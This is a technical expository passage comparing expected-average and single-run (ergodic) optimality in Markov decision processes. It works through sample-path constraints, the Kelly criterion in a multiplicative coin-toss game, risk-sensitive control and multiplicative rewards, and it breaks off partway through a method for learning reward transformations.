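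Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, give the example of a file-hosting service where a user has a 20 percent chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80 percent chance of a 20 kB/s one. The expected speed is 416 kB/s. This average makes sense for the administrator, who serves many users, but a single user cares more about the chance of a fast connection.

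In a finite problem where the best average is the same from every state, this conflict can't arise for an optimal agent. By the proof above, almost no run under any policy does better than g in the long run. A stationary policy that is optimal from every state earns g on almost every run, because each of its recurrent classes has an average of g. So in weakly communicating problems, the policy that is best on average over many runs is also best for an agent that runs once. The conflict arises in the gamble because the agent can't reverse the outcome. If it could go back and toss again, it would do so until it got the 10.

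### Constraints on every run

The same distinction matters when an agent has to limit a cost as well as maximise a reward. Ross and Varadarajan compared two such limits in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). The more common one applies to the expected average cost, while theirs requires the average cost along the run to stay within the limit with probability one.

Suppose an agent starts in room A, where it earns a reward of 1 per step at no cost. It can walk through a one-way door to room B, where it earns a reward of 2 per step at a cost of 1 per step. The average cost must be at most 0.5.

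If the limit applies to the expected cost, the agent can toss a fair coin once to decide whether to stay in A forever or go to B. Its expected reward is then 1.5 and its expected cost is 0.5, which meets the limit. But half of the runs have an average cost of 1, twice the limit. A stationary policy can't do this, because an agent that leaves A with any positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually. The best stationary policy that meets the limit never leaves A and earns only 1. If the limit applies to every run, the best policy is to stay in A, which is stationary.

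This example is typical. Ross and Varadarajan found that when the limit applies to expected cost, there may be no stationary policy that is close to optimal. When it applies to the cost of each run, communicating problems have nearly optimal stationary policies if at least one policy meets the limit, and they construct these by linear programming. Two years later, in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, they extended the existence result to all finite problems by splitting the state space into its maximal recurrent classes and the remaining states.

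To see why these policies are only nearly optimal, suppose the door opens both ways and walking through it takes one step with no reward or cost. Under a stationary policy that changes rooms with a small probability ε at every step, the agent spends half its time in each room. On almost every run, its average reward is 1.5 × (1 − ε) and its average cost is just under 0.5. To average exactly 1.5, the agent has to make its stays longer and longer so that the fraction of time spent walking goes to zero, which requires it to remember how long it has been in the room.

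A limit on expected cost can also conflict with *Bellman's principle of optimality*, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy may violate this principle, and that limits on every run don't cause this problem. In the one-way door example, an agent whose coin toss kept it in A is still in A a step later, but if it planned again from there, it would toss the coin again. Dynamic programming relies on the principle, so the objection to limits on expected cost is practical as well as philosophical.

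### Expected value or probability of success

Researchers in verification, the branch of computer science that proves that systems meet their specifications, treat the two views as separate goals. The *expectation* objective is to maximise the expected long-run average. The *satisfaction* objective is to maximise the probability that a run's average reaches a target. Between a certain 4 and the gamble on 10 or 0, the gamble is better under the expectation objective. Under the satisfaction objective, the choice depends on the target. With a target of 4, the certain option is better because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 1/2. With a target of 6, the gamble is better because the certain option cannot reach the target.

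Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the expected long-run average while requiring a minimum probability that the average reaches a given level. One of their examples is an investor who wants the highest expected long-run return with at least a 95 percent chance of not making a loss. They prove that the best strategy may need both randomness and memory, even with a single reward function.

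The gamble shows why, if the agent can stay at 4 per step for as long as it likes before gambling. Suppose it must average at least 4 with probability at least 75 percent. If it never gambles, it earns 4. If it gambles with the same positive probability at every step, it will certainly gamble eventually, so its chance of success is only 50 percent. The best plan is to toss a private coin once, gamble on heads, and otherwise stay for good. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and has an expected average of 4.5. Restricting the agent to stationary policies doesn't lower the best expected average it can achieve, but it can do so when a probability guarantee is added. Chatterjee and colleagues can still find the best strategy for a single reward in polynomial time.

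Some guarantees cover every possible run, including those with probability zero. If the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the average over endless fair tosses is 1/2 *almost surely*, but the best *sure* guarantee is 0, because every toss could land tails. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines a modest guarantee on all runs with a higher one that holds with probability one. This combination is useful when a very bad outcome is unacceptable, however unlikely.

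That work uses a stricter kind of average, the *window mean payoff*. From some point on, the average counted from any step has to exceed a threshold within a limited number of steps. The ordinary average of the schedule with doubling blocks has a lower limit of 1/3, but the schedule fails this test for every positive threshold because its droughts get longer without limit. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) studies how to maximise the expected window mean payoff while keeping a guarantee. For an agent that runs once, a limit on the length of droughts is probably closer to what people want than any statement about infinite time.

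### Ergodic reward processes

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, study when the average reward over a single run matches the expected reward. They fix a policy and consider only the resulting sequence of rewards. This sequence is strictly *ergodic* if, at every step t, the expected reward E[R_t] equals the average along almost every run. It is *asymptotically* ergodic if this holds in the limit as t grows.

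Howard's toymaker illustrates the difference when he always advertises and does research. If he starts with a popular toy, his expected reward is 4 at the first step, then 2.2, 2.02, 2.002 and so on, while his long-run average reward is 2 on almost every run. His reward process is therefore asymptotically ergodic but not strictly ergodic. If he instead starts with a popular toy with probability 7/9, the long-run fraction of steps on which he has one, his expected reward is 2 at every step and the process is also strictly ergodic.

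Baumann and colleagues prove that the reward process is strictly ergodic if the chain is aperiodic, can get from any state to any other, and starts from its long-run distribution. They also prove that it is asymptotically ergodic if the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, wherever it starts. Aperiodicity is not necessary for strict ergodicity. The ring of three states with rewards 3, 0, 0 is periodic, but if the starting state is chosen uniformly at random, the expected reward is 1 at every step and the average is 1 on every run.

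Neither definition is quite the same as asking whether a run's average equals the gain:

| Reward process | Expected reward at step t | Gain | Average along a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious toymaker | approaches 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring with rewards 3, 0, 0, from state 1 | cycles through 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble on 10 or 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 or 0 |
| Fair coin between doubling schedules | 1/2 | 1/2 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |

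The ring fails even the asymptotic definition when it starts from a fixed state, but an agent on it earns its gain on every run. This is what matters to an agent that cares about its long-run average, and a single recurrent class is enough to ensure it. A policy with several recurrent classes also has this property if they all have the same average. Baumann and colleagues point out that constant rewards are ergodic whatever the chain looks like.

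They also note that not every policy needs a single recurrent class, as long as the optimal policy has one and the agent can reach that class from every state. Some policies may then get stuck in bad regions, but an agent that learns the optimal policy will not.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues introduce the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and has no risk. On average, the direct route earns 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing after that.

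The direct route has the higher expected value per trip, but the safe route has the higher average reward. The safe route earns 80/20 = 4 per step. On the direct route the robot completes 99 deliveries on average before its destruction, so its expected total over all time is 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. This total divided by T goes to zero as T grows, so the direct route's gain is 0. The expected value of 89 per trip assumes that the robot starts the trip intact, while the gain also counts the steps after its destruction.

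Whether the direct route is a mistake therefore depends on how long the robot has to work. The direct route has the higher expected total up to about 1,900 steps, or 190 direct trips, and the safe route has the higher expected total after that. With discounting, if the robot receives the points for each trip at its end, the safe route is better only when γ is above about 0.9992, so an agent with the common setting of γ = 0.99 would choose the direct route through the crowd. The example is a good argument against short horizons and low discount factors, but not against taking an expectation.

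Baumann and colleagues count fatal states like this one among the causes of non-ergodic rewards. This holds under their strict definition, because the expected reward is positive early on while the time average on almost every run is 0. Under the asymptotic definition, the direct route's rewards are ergodic, because destruction is the only recurrent class, so the expected reward and the time average on almost every run both fall to 0.

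A fatal state makes long-run averages differ between runs only if some runs escape it. Suppose that the robot could cross the crowd just once to reach a district where it safely earns 6 per step. Crossing has a gain of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, compared with 4 for staying, so it is better under the average-reward criterion even though one robot in a hundred ends with an average of 0.

Not knowing where the robot is can have the same effect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the robot might be deployed in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. Suppose the direct route is harmless in the town, where it earns 9 per step, but has the 1 percent risk in the city. A robot that can tell where it is takes the direct route in the town and the safe route in the city. If it can't tell and the two are equally likely, the direct route has the higher expected average, 4.5 against 4 for the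 safe route, even though it ends in destruction in half of the cases.

Baumann and colleagues base their claim that average-reward learning would not solve the ergodicity problem on a different example, a coin-toss game in which wealth grows or shrinks by a percentage at every step. Wealth can take infinitely many values, so the theorems for finite problems don't cover the game.

### Single-run optimality with infinitely many states

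Many ordinary problems also have infinitely many states, such as a queue with no maximum length. Cavazos-Cadena, Montes-de-Oca and Sladký (2015), in *Sample-Path Optimal Stationary Policies in Stable Markov Decision Chains*, consider an expected average appropriate for a controller who repeats the same random experiment many times under similar conditions, but not for one who runs it once. They study a criterion for individual runs. A policy is *sample-path optimal* with value g if, from every starting state, its running average converges to g with probability one, and the upper limit of any other policy's running average is at most g with probability one.

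The proof above shows that an optimal stationary policy has this property in a weakly communicating finite problem. With infinitely many states, the proof can fail because the relative values h may be unbounded, so h(last state)/T may not vanish, and the noise terms may be too large to average out. If h is bounded, the proof works unchanged.

For unbounded h, the usual substitute is a condition that Hordijk formulated in 1974. Choose a fixed state z, such as the empty queue. A function ℓ with values of at least 1 is a *Lyapunov function* for the rewards if, for every state s and action a,

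1 + |r(s, a)| + Σ over s′ ≠ z of p(s′|s, a) ℓ(s′) ≤ ℓ(s),

along with two technical conditions. Applying the inequality again and again shows that ℓ(s) is an upper bound on two things added together: the expected number of steps until the process next visits z, and the expected total size of the rewards on the way. This bound applies to every policy, so the process keeps coming back to z whatever the agent does.

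One example is a queue that, at each step, shrinks by one customer with probability 0.6 or grows by one with probability 0.4, and costs 1 per waiting customer. The function ℓ(x) = 2.5x² + 17.5x + 15 satisfies the inequality. Starting from ten customers, the queue takes 50 steps on average to empty, and the expected cost until then is 375. These add up to 425, which is below ℓ(10) = 440.

Hordijk proved that with a Lyapunov function, the optimality equation has a solution whose relative values are at most a constant times ℓ, and that the resulting stationary policy has the best expected average. In *Denumerable controlled Markov chains with average reward criterion* (1995), Cavazos-Cadena and Fernández-Gaucherand proved that this policy's average converges to g on almost every run, and that under any other policy the lower limit of the running average is at most g. This leaves open whether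 another policy's average could repeatedly rise above g.

*A Counterexample on Sample-Path Optimality in Stable Markov Decision Chains* (Cavazos-Cadena, Montes-de-Oca and Sladký, 2014) gives a problem that has a Lyapunov function but no sample-path optimal stationary policy.

A lottery shows how this can happen. At each step, the agent can take one free ticket, numbered 10 or higher, or take no ticket. Ticket n wins a prize of n with probability 1/(n ln n), and collecting a prize takes one extra step. The expected prize is 1/ln n, which is highest for ticket 10. An agent that always takes ticket 10 earns about 0.42 per step on almost every run, and this is the best expected average. The lottery has a Lyapunov function that equals 1.5 when the agent is choosing a ticket and n + 1 when it is collecting prize n.

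Now suppose the agent takes ticket t at step t. Its expected reward at that step is about 1/ln t, so its expected average goes to zero. But the winning chances 1/(t ln t) add up to infinity, so with probability one it wins infinitely often. The expected number of wins is only 0.69 between step 1,000 and step 1 million, and 0.69 again between step 1 million and step 1 trillion. A win at step t gives a reward of t, which lifts the running average to about 1 or more, well above 0.42. With ticket 5t instead, the peaks would reach 5, and larger multiples would raise them further, so no number g can be an upper bound for all policies.

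The running average falls back after each peak, and its lower limit is 0, so there is little reason to aim for the peaks. The counterexample shows that sample-path optimality is a strict requirement, because a policy fails it if another policy's running average keeps peaking above its own, even if the peaks are brief and become rarer over time. By the 1995 criterion, which uses the lower limit, taking ticket 10 every time is still the best policy.

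The 2015 paper restores the stronger result by also requiring the long-run expected average of ℓ² to be finite under every policy. The stationary policy from the optimality equation is then sample-path optimal. The condition uses ℓ² because the relative values are at most a constant times ℓ, so the average of ℓ² limits the variance of the noise. Cavazos-Cadena and colleagues show that the noise averages out to zero using Kolmogorov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a running sum of mean-zero noise ever gets far from zero. The lottery violates the condition. The prize for ticket n contributes roughly n²/(n ln n) = n/ln n to the expected value of ℓ², and this contribution grows without limit as the agent moves to larger tickets.

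An earlier version by Cavazos-Cadena and Montes-de-Oca (2012), in *Sample-Path Optimality in Average Markov Decision Chains*, made the stronger assumption that some power of ℓ higher than the square has its own Lyapunov function. They showed that a single-server queue satisfies this assumption if, for every action, the server can on average handle more customers than arrive, and if very large batches of arrivals are rare enough. When the cost grows in proportion to the queue, the second condition means that the seventh power of the number of arrivals per step has a finite expected value, which is true in most models of waiting lines.

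For more general state spaces, *Sample-path optimality and variance-minimization of average cost Markov control processes* (1999) gives conditions under which a stationary policy is sample-path optimal exactly when it has the best expected average. One of these policies also has the smallest long-run variance, so a cautious agent can choose it over others that earn the same average on every run. The Lyapunov condition fails in the coin-toss game because wealth doesn't keep returning to a fixed level.

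## When expectation and time limit cannot be swapped

If rewards can grow without bound, the expected average and the single-run average can differ even when the process has only one recurrent class. Suppose a process survives each step with probability 1/2, earns a reward of 2ⁿ at step n if it is still alive, and earns nothing after it dies. The expected reward at step n is (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, so the expected average over T steps is 1 for every T. But almost every run dies after finitely many steps, so its total reward is finite and its average tends to 0 as T grows.

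An agent choosing between this process and a sure reward of 1/2 per step will therefore choose differently depending on which average it maximises. The process has the higher expected average, 1 against 1/2, but the lower single-run average, 0 against 1/2. Unlike the gamble on 10 or 0, which had two recurrent classes, this process has death as its only recurrent state. Its running average also converges on almost every run, whereas those of the doubling schedules never converged.

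The order matters here because the rewards have no upper bound. Of the four criteria in the previous section, the two that take the expectation first give 1 and the two that take the limit first give 0. With bounded rewards, E[lim sup A_T] could not be less than either expectation-first value. If the payments stopped growing at 1,024, their expected total over all time would be 11, so the expected average would also go to zero. The sure reward would then have the higher expected total after about 22 steps.

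Very few runs account for most of the expected value. The expected total over 1,000 steps is 1,000. All but one in a million runs die within the first 20 steps, and together they contribute only about 18 to that total. The other 982 comes from the one run in a million that survives longer.

Howard's evaluation equation has a solution for this process, but a misleading one. Call the state n if the process is alive and has paid n times, so that the expected next payment is ½ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2ⁿ. The equation for the dead state gives g = 0. If the dead state has relative value 0, the other equations are

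h(n) = 2ⁿ + ½ h(n + 1),

and h(n) = −n · 2ⁿ solves them. States that can only bring positive rewards thus get negative values. The expected total after T steps is still T·g + h(start) − E[h(last state)], as in the earlier proof for finite problems. The first two terms are 0, and the third is 2⁻ᵀ × T × 2ᵀ = T. The whole expected total is in the term that vanishes, after division by T, when there are finitely many states.

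### The coin-toss game

This can also happen in a process that never dies out. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a fair coin toss that turns 1 dollar into 1.50 on heads and 0.60 on tails. The long-run result depends on how the game repeats. In *additive* repetition, every round adds 0.50 or takes away 0.40, however much the player has. The expected change is 0.05 per round, and so is the average change along almost every run.

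In *multiplicative* repetition, every round multiplies the player's current wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. Their mean is 1.1025, but three of the four are losses.

Baumann and colleagues use a version in which the player stakes a fraction α of current wealth in each round, gaining 50 percent of the stake on heads and losing 40 percent of it on tails. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + 0.5α or 1 − 0.4α. The mean of these factors is 1 + 0.05α, and the tosses are independent, so expected wealth after T rounds is

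E[W_T] = W₀ · (1 + 0.05α)ᵀ.

Along a single run, close to half of the tosses are heads in the long run. Over two rounds with one head and one tail, wealth changes by the factor (1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α), so the typical factor per round is its square root:

√((1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α)) = √(1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²).

The expression under the root is largest where 0.1 − 0.4α = 0, at α = 0.25. It equals 1 at α = 0.5, and beyond that point wealth shrinks towards zero on almost every run. For a player who starts with 100, the results are:

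| Stake α | Expected factor per round | Typical factor per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0125 | 1.006 | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 1 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.0375 | 0.981 | 3,970 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.949 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

A player who stakes everything needs about 56 percent heads to come out ahead. About 14 percent of players manage this over 100 rounds, but only about one in 7,000 over 1,000 rounds.

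The stake with the highest typical growth is called the *Kelly fraction*. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable channel. He found that, at fair odds, the highest possible growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. If the tips are right 60 percent of the time and bets pay even money, the gambler should stake 20 percent of capital on each one. Capital then grows by about 0.029 doublings per bet, matching the 0.029 bits the channel transmits per tip.

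Maximising expected wealth, by contrast, favours betting as much as the rules permit on any even-money bet with a winning chance above one half, however small the advantage (*On Kelly Betting*, 2017). With a winning chance of 51 percent, the Kelly fraction is 2 percent. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 2 percent per bet, but the first loss leaves the bettor with nothing.

### Would average-reward learning stake everything?

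Baumann and colleagues claim that average-reward learning would choose α = 1 because it takes an expected value before the time limit. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) had written more cautiously that average-reward learning "may fall into the same trap" as conventional methods. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) also warn that average-reward learning may lead to similarly risky policies.

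The claim needs a definition of the reward. If the reward is the change in wealth in each round, the total after T rounds is W_T − W₀, and the expected average is

W₀ · ((1 + 0.05α)ᵀ − 1) / T.

The expected average goes to infinity for every positive α, since exponential growth outpaces division by T. The expected-average criterion therefore rules out only α = 0 and ranks all positive stakes equally. Expected wealth after any fixed number of rounds breaks the tie in favour of α = 1, as does the overtaking criterion, because the lead of α = 1 over any smaller fixed stake grows without limit. Baumann and colleagues are right about these comparisons, but the long-run average alone doesn't select α = 1.

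The single-run average doesn't find the Kelly fraction either:

| Stake | Expected average | Average along almost every run |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < α < 0.5 | infinite | infinite |
| α = 0.5 | infinite | no limit |
| 0.5 < α ≤ 1 | infinite | 0 |

For stakes between 0 and 0.5, wealth grows exponentially on almost every run, so the average winnings per round tend to infinity. A stake of 0.01 therefore has the same infinite average as one of 0.25, although wealth grows much faster at 0.25. At α = 0.5 the two factors are 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel, so wealth returns to its starting level whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. Between these returns it makes ever larger excursions, and the average keeps swinging between values near 0 and arbitrarily high ones. Taking the limit first rules out the ruinous stakes, which the expected average doesn't, but an average per step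 is still a poor measure of anything that grows exponentially.

Discounting doesn't help. With γ = 0.9 and a starting wealth of 100, the expected discounted winnings are about 91 for α = 1 and 14 for α = 0.25. A full stake is best at every γ below 1/1.05 (about 0.952), where its value is finite. At or above that threshold its value is infinite, and as γ approaches 1, the values of smaller and smaller stakes become infinite too. Blackwell's approach of letting γ approach 1 therefore can't rank the stakes.

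The reward in each round depends on past winnings, so the problem isn't Markov unless the state includes wealth. Baumann and colleagues point out that adding wealth to the state doesn't make the rewards ergodic, because wealth never settles into a stable distribution.

A small change to the rules bounds the rewards while keeping the same coin and stakes. Suppose the player must immediately withdraw any wealth above 100, and only these withdrawals count as rewards. No withdrawal can exceed 50. With a stake of 0.25, log wealth would rise by 0.0062 per round on average without withdrawals. Because wealth is capped at 100, withdrawals must cancel this growth in the long run. Withdrawing x lowers log wealth by ln(1 + x/100), which is slightly less than x/100, so the player withdraws slightly more than 0.62 per round on average. With a stake of 0.5 or more, log wealth has no upward drift and the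 average withdrawal is 0. The expected average now equals the single-run average, and the best fixed stake is close to 0.25, so average reward does not favour reckless bets here.

### Log wealth as the reward

The original game also gives a clear answer if the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, ln W_t − ln W_{t−1}. In each round this reward is ln(1 + 0.5α) or ln(1 − 0.4α) with equal probability, whatever the player's wealth. For a fixed α these rewards are bounded, independent and identically distributed. The expected average and the average along almost every run are therefore equal:

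½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α).

This is the logarithm of the typical growth factor, so α = 0.25 is optimal for both orders of expectation and time limit. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, which the average-reward criterion handles well.

Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity an *ergodic observable* if it is ergodic in the strict sense. Examples are the change in wealth under additive repetition and the change in log wealth under multiplicative repetition. They therefore object to a textbook passage by Chernoff and Moses that advises repeating a game many times if it is favourable in expectation. The advice is correct for additive repetition, but a player who follows it in the multiplicative game at α = 1 loses nearly everything.

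The logarithm is the right transformation only if a round multiplies wealth by a random factor that doesn't depend on wealth. If the game also charged a fixed fee of 1 per round, the fee would barely affect a rich player but would ruin a poor one. Neither the change in wealth nor the change in log wealth would then have a constant expected value. A designer who wants an agent to maximise long-run growth therefore has to know or learn how rewards depend on what the agent has already accumulated.

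### Many runs or long runs

Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, study what happens between one run and infinitely many, when the number of runs N and the time t are both finite. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard model of asset prices, in which random percentage changes occur continuously. With drift μ and volatility σ, a run that starts at 1 has the value

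x(t) = exp((μ − σ²/2)·t + σB(t)),

where B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose typical distance from zero grows like √t. The expected value of x(t) is exp(μt). Peters and Klein average x(t) over N independent runs and define the growth rate of this average as

G(t, N) = (1/t) · ln( (x₁(t) + … + x_N(t)) / N ).

If N goes to infinity at a fixed time t, G approaches μ. If t goes to infinity with N fixed, G approaches μ − σ²/2, however large N is. In their simulations μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.2, so the growth rate is 0.05 in the first limit and −0.05 in the second.

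The proof for fixed N uses the fact that the average of the runs lies between the smallest and the largest. All N runs share the factor exp((μ − σ²/2)t) and differ only through σB(t). The largest and smallest of a fixed number of Brownian motions grow in magnitude only about as fast as √t, so both go to zero after division by t. Both bounds on G therefore converge to μ − σ²/2.

Averaging over more runs delays the decline only slightly. Peters and Klein measured how long it takes for the typical average of N runs to differ from the expected value by 1. Their results fit the formula 9.46 + 3.88 ln N, so each doubling of N adds about 2.7 units of time. Equivalently, the number of runs needed to keep the average close to the expected value grows exponentially with time.

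The same is true of the coin-toss game at α = 1. Expected wealth is the sum, over every possible number of heads, of its probability times the resulting wealth. A head multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a tail by 0.6, so most of this sum comes from lucky runs with about 1.5/(1.5 + 0.6) = 71 percent heads. About one run in 60,000 has at least 71 heads in 100 tosses. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ has at least 714 heads in 1,000 tosses, so no feasible simulation of 1,000 tosses would come close to the expected value.

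These calculations average the wealth of players who never help each other. The result is different if players share their wealth equally after every round. When players stake everything, the typical growth factor per round is 0.949 for a player alone, 0.998 for two who share, and 1.016 for three. The factor approaches 1.05 as the group grows, so the wealth of a large group that pools its money typically grows at close to the rate of expected wealth.

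### A criterion that contains both growth rates

Howard and Matheson extended average-reward dynamic programming to decision makers who care about risk in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Their criterion replaces the expected total reward by the expectation of an exponential:

J(θ) = lim_{T→∞} −(1/(θT)) · ln E[ exp(−θ(R₁ + … + R_T)) ].

A positive θ gives more weight to bad totals, and a negative θ gives more weight to good ones. J(θ) is the *certain equivalent gain*, the constant reward per step that a decision maker with this attitude to risk would consider as good as the random rewards. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, explain that for small θ, the exponential formula is approximately the expected total minus θ/2 times the variance of the total. In finite problems, J(θ) approaches the ordinary gain as θ goes to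 0.

If the rewards are changes in log wealth, this criterion connects the growth rate of expected wealth to the typical growth rate. The rewards then add up to ln(W_T/W₀), and the exponential turns this into a power of wealth:

J(θ) = lim_{T→∞} −(1/(θT)) · ln E[ (W_T/W₀)^(−θ) ].

At θ = −1 this is the growth rate of expected wealth. As θ goes to 0 it becomes the expected growth rate of log wealth, which is also the growth rate along almost every run. In the coin-toss game, the best stake satisfies

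(1 + 0.5α)/(1 − 0.4α) = 1.25^(1/(1+θ)),

unless that would require staking more than everything. The solutions are:

| θ | Best stake | Typical factor per round at that stake |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (expected wealth) | 1 | 0.949 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 (log wealth) | 0.25 | 1.0062 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.0047 |

The full stake is best for every θ from −1 up to about −0.76. The criterion is well established in finance. Davis (2010), in *Asset Management via Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, applies it to the logarithm of a portfolio's value and notes that θ = 0 gives the Kelly portfolio. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) describes values of θ above 0 as more conservative than Kelly and values between −1 and 0 as overbetting. Many investors stake less than the Kelly fraction because staking the full fraction can lead to large temporary losses. At θ = 1,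 the player stakes half as much as at θ = 0 and gets about three quarters of the growth.

Howard and Matheson's criterion has its own version of Howard's evaluation equation, in which products replace sums. For a fixed policy in a finite problem it is

λ·u(s) = e^(−θr(s)) · Σ p(s′|s) u(s′), with J(θ) = −ln(λ)/θ.

The values u(s) are positive and play the role of relative values. *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration* (2023) points out that they are unique up to a constant factor, whereas ordinary relative values are unique up to an added constant. Howard and Matheson assumed that, under every stationary policy, the chain is aperiodic and all its states form one recurrent class. Then λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with no negative entries, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that it has the required properties. Howard and Matheson also developed a form of policy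 iteration that finds the best stationary policy.

The toymaker's best policy depends on θ. Suppose each action always yields its expected reward. At θ = 0.1, he should still advertise popular toys and do research on unpopular ones, but his certain equivalent gain is 0.95 instead of 2. At θ = 0.5, he should do neither, which gives a certain equivalent gain of −1.99, compared with −2.63 if he did both.

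Despite these negative numbers, he averages 2 per step with the ambitious policy and 1 with the cautious one on almost every run. The exponential gives enormous weight to runs in which his toys are unpopular for an exceptionally long time, and such runs become exponentially rare as T grows. For any θ other than 0, the criterion can therefore differ from the single-run average even in a finite problem with bounded rewards. Expected wealth is misleading in the coin-toss game for the same reason, except that the rare runs there are the lucky ones.

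Rare runs can also make the risk-sensitive criterion depend on the starting state when the ordinary average doesn't. Suppose an agent in room A incurs a cost of 2 per step and moves with probability 1/2 at each step to room B, where it incurs no more costs. The long-run average cost is 0 from both rooms. For costs, the risk-sensitive criterion is the limit of (1/(γT)) ln E[exp(γ × total cost)], where γ is a risk parameter, not a discount factor. With γ = 1, the runs that are still in A after T steps contribute (½e²)ᵀ, or about 3.69ᵀ, to the expectation, so the risk-sensitive cost is ln 3.69 = 1.31 from A and 0 from B. If γ is below about 0.35, it is 0 from both rooms. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that, for general state spaces, proofs of the optimality equation usually need the risk parameter to be small enough, a condition that the ordinary average-reward theory doesn't need.

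### Multiplicative rewards

The exponential of a sum is a product, so risk-sensitive control is a special case of problems in which rewards multiply. Baier and colleagues study these problems in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*. Each state has a positive factor, the value of a run is the limit of the product of its factors, and the value of a policy is the expectation of that limit. If the product doesn't converge, they use its upper or lower limit. They take the limit before the expectation, the opposite order to the usual average-reward criterion.

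Their first example is a plant population that grows by 30 percent in a good year and shrinks by 25 percent in a bad one. If both are equally likely, the expected population grows by 2.5 percent a year. But the typical yearly growth factor is √(1.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.987, so almost every individual population dies out. A typical population grows in the long run only if more than 52.3 percent of years are good, while the expected population grows if more than 45.5 percent are. Between these two percentages, the expected population goes to infinity while almost every individual population goes to zero.

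For a chain with all its states in one recurrent class, the behavior of the product depends on the long-run average of the logarithms of the factors. If this average is negative, the product goes to 0 on almost every run, and if it is positive, the product goes to infinity. If it is zero and the factors around every loop multiply to 1, the product stays between two positive bounds. If it is zero and some loop has a different product, the running product comes arbitrarily close to 0 and also exceeds every bound, as in the coin-toss game at α = 0.5. Like the single-run average of winnings, this rule separates growth from decline but doesn't compare rates of growth, so it ranks α = 0.01 equal to α = 0.25.

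Transient states matter more when rewards multiply than when they add up. Suppose a process doubles its product at every step and, after each doubling, either continues or stops for good, each with probability 1/2. The final product is finite on almost every run, because the process stops with probability 1. But the expected final product x would have to satisfy x = 2 × (½x + ½) = x + 1, which has no finite solution, so the expectation is infinite. This is the multiplicative form of the process that pays 2ⁿ. If the factor is 4 instead of 2, the equation becomes x = 4 × (½x + ½) = 2x + 2, whose only finite solution is x = −2. The true expectation is again infinite. As with Howard's equation at the start, the formal solution is negative although all the rewards are positive.

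Expected products and expected logarithms can also rank options differently when a process is certain to stop. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a guaranteed factor of 4 and a process that doubles once, then after each doubling has a 2/5 chance of doubling again and otherwise stops. The process has the higher expected product, 6 compared with 4, but the lower expected base-2 logarithm, 5/3 compared with 2. The long-run growth rate is zero for both options, so it doesn't distinguish them.

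These values can be hard to compute, even for a fixed policy. It is easy to check whether the value of a recurrent class is either 0 or infinite, rather than something in between. Deciding whether it is 0 or infinite can require comparing products such as 13ᵃ × 3ᵇ and 10ᶜ × 4ᵈ, where the exponents may have so many digits that the products are too long to write out. No known method does this in polynomial time in general, although one would exist if either of two well-known conjectures in number theory were true. When the agent can choose its actions, Baier and colleagues' method needs only polynomial memory. The computation takes polynomial time if the process is certain to reach a state where the product stops changing, whatever the agent does.

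## Training agents for a single long run

The change in log wealth is the right reward for the coin-toss game, but in most problems nobody knows in advance how the next reward depends on what the agent has already collected. Researchers have tried learning a suitable transformation of the rewards from data, estimating growth directly from the rewards, and changing the training episodes while keeping the rewards the same.

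### Learning the transformation from one run

Let R be the agent's running total, including whatever it starts with. In the 2025 version of their paper on non-ergodic reward increments, Baumann and colleagues look for a function h such that the changes in h(R) behave the same way throughout a run. The expected change then equals the average change along almost every run. Checking the whole distribution of the changes would take too much data, so they only require the changes in h(R) to have the same variance at every level of R. The method has four steps:

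1. Record one run, and note the total R before each step and the logarithm of the squared change in R at that step.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these points. Undoing the logarithm gives v(u), the typical squared change when the total is u.
3. Compute h(x) as the integral of 1/√v(u) up to x.
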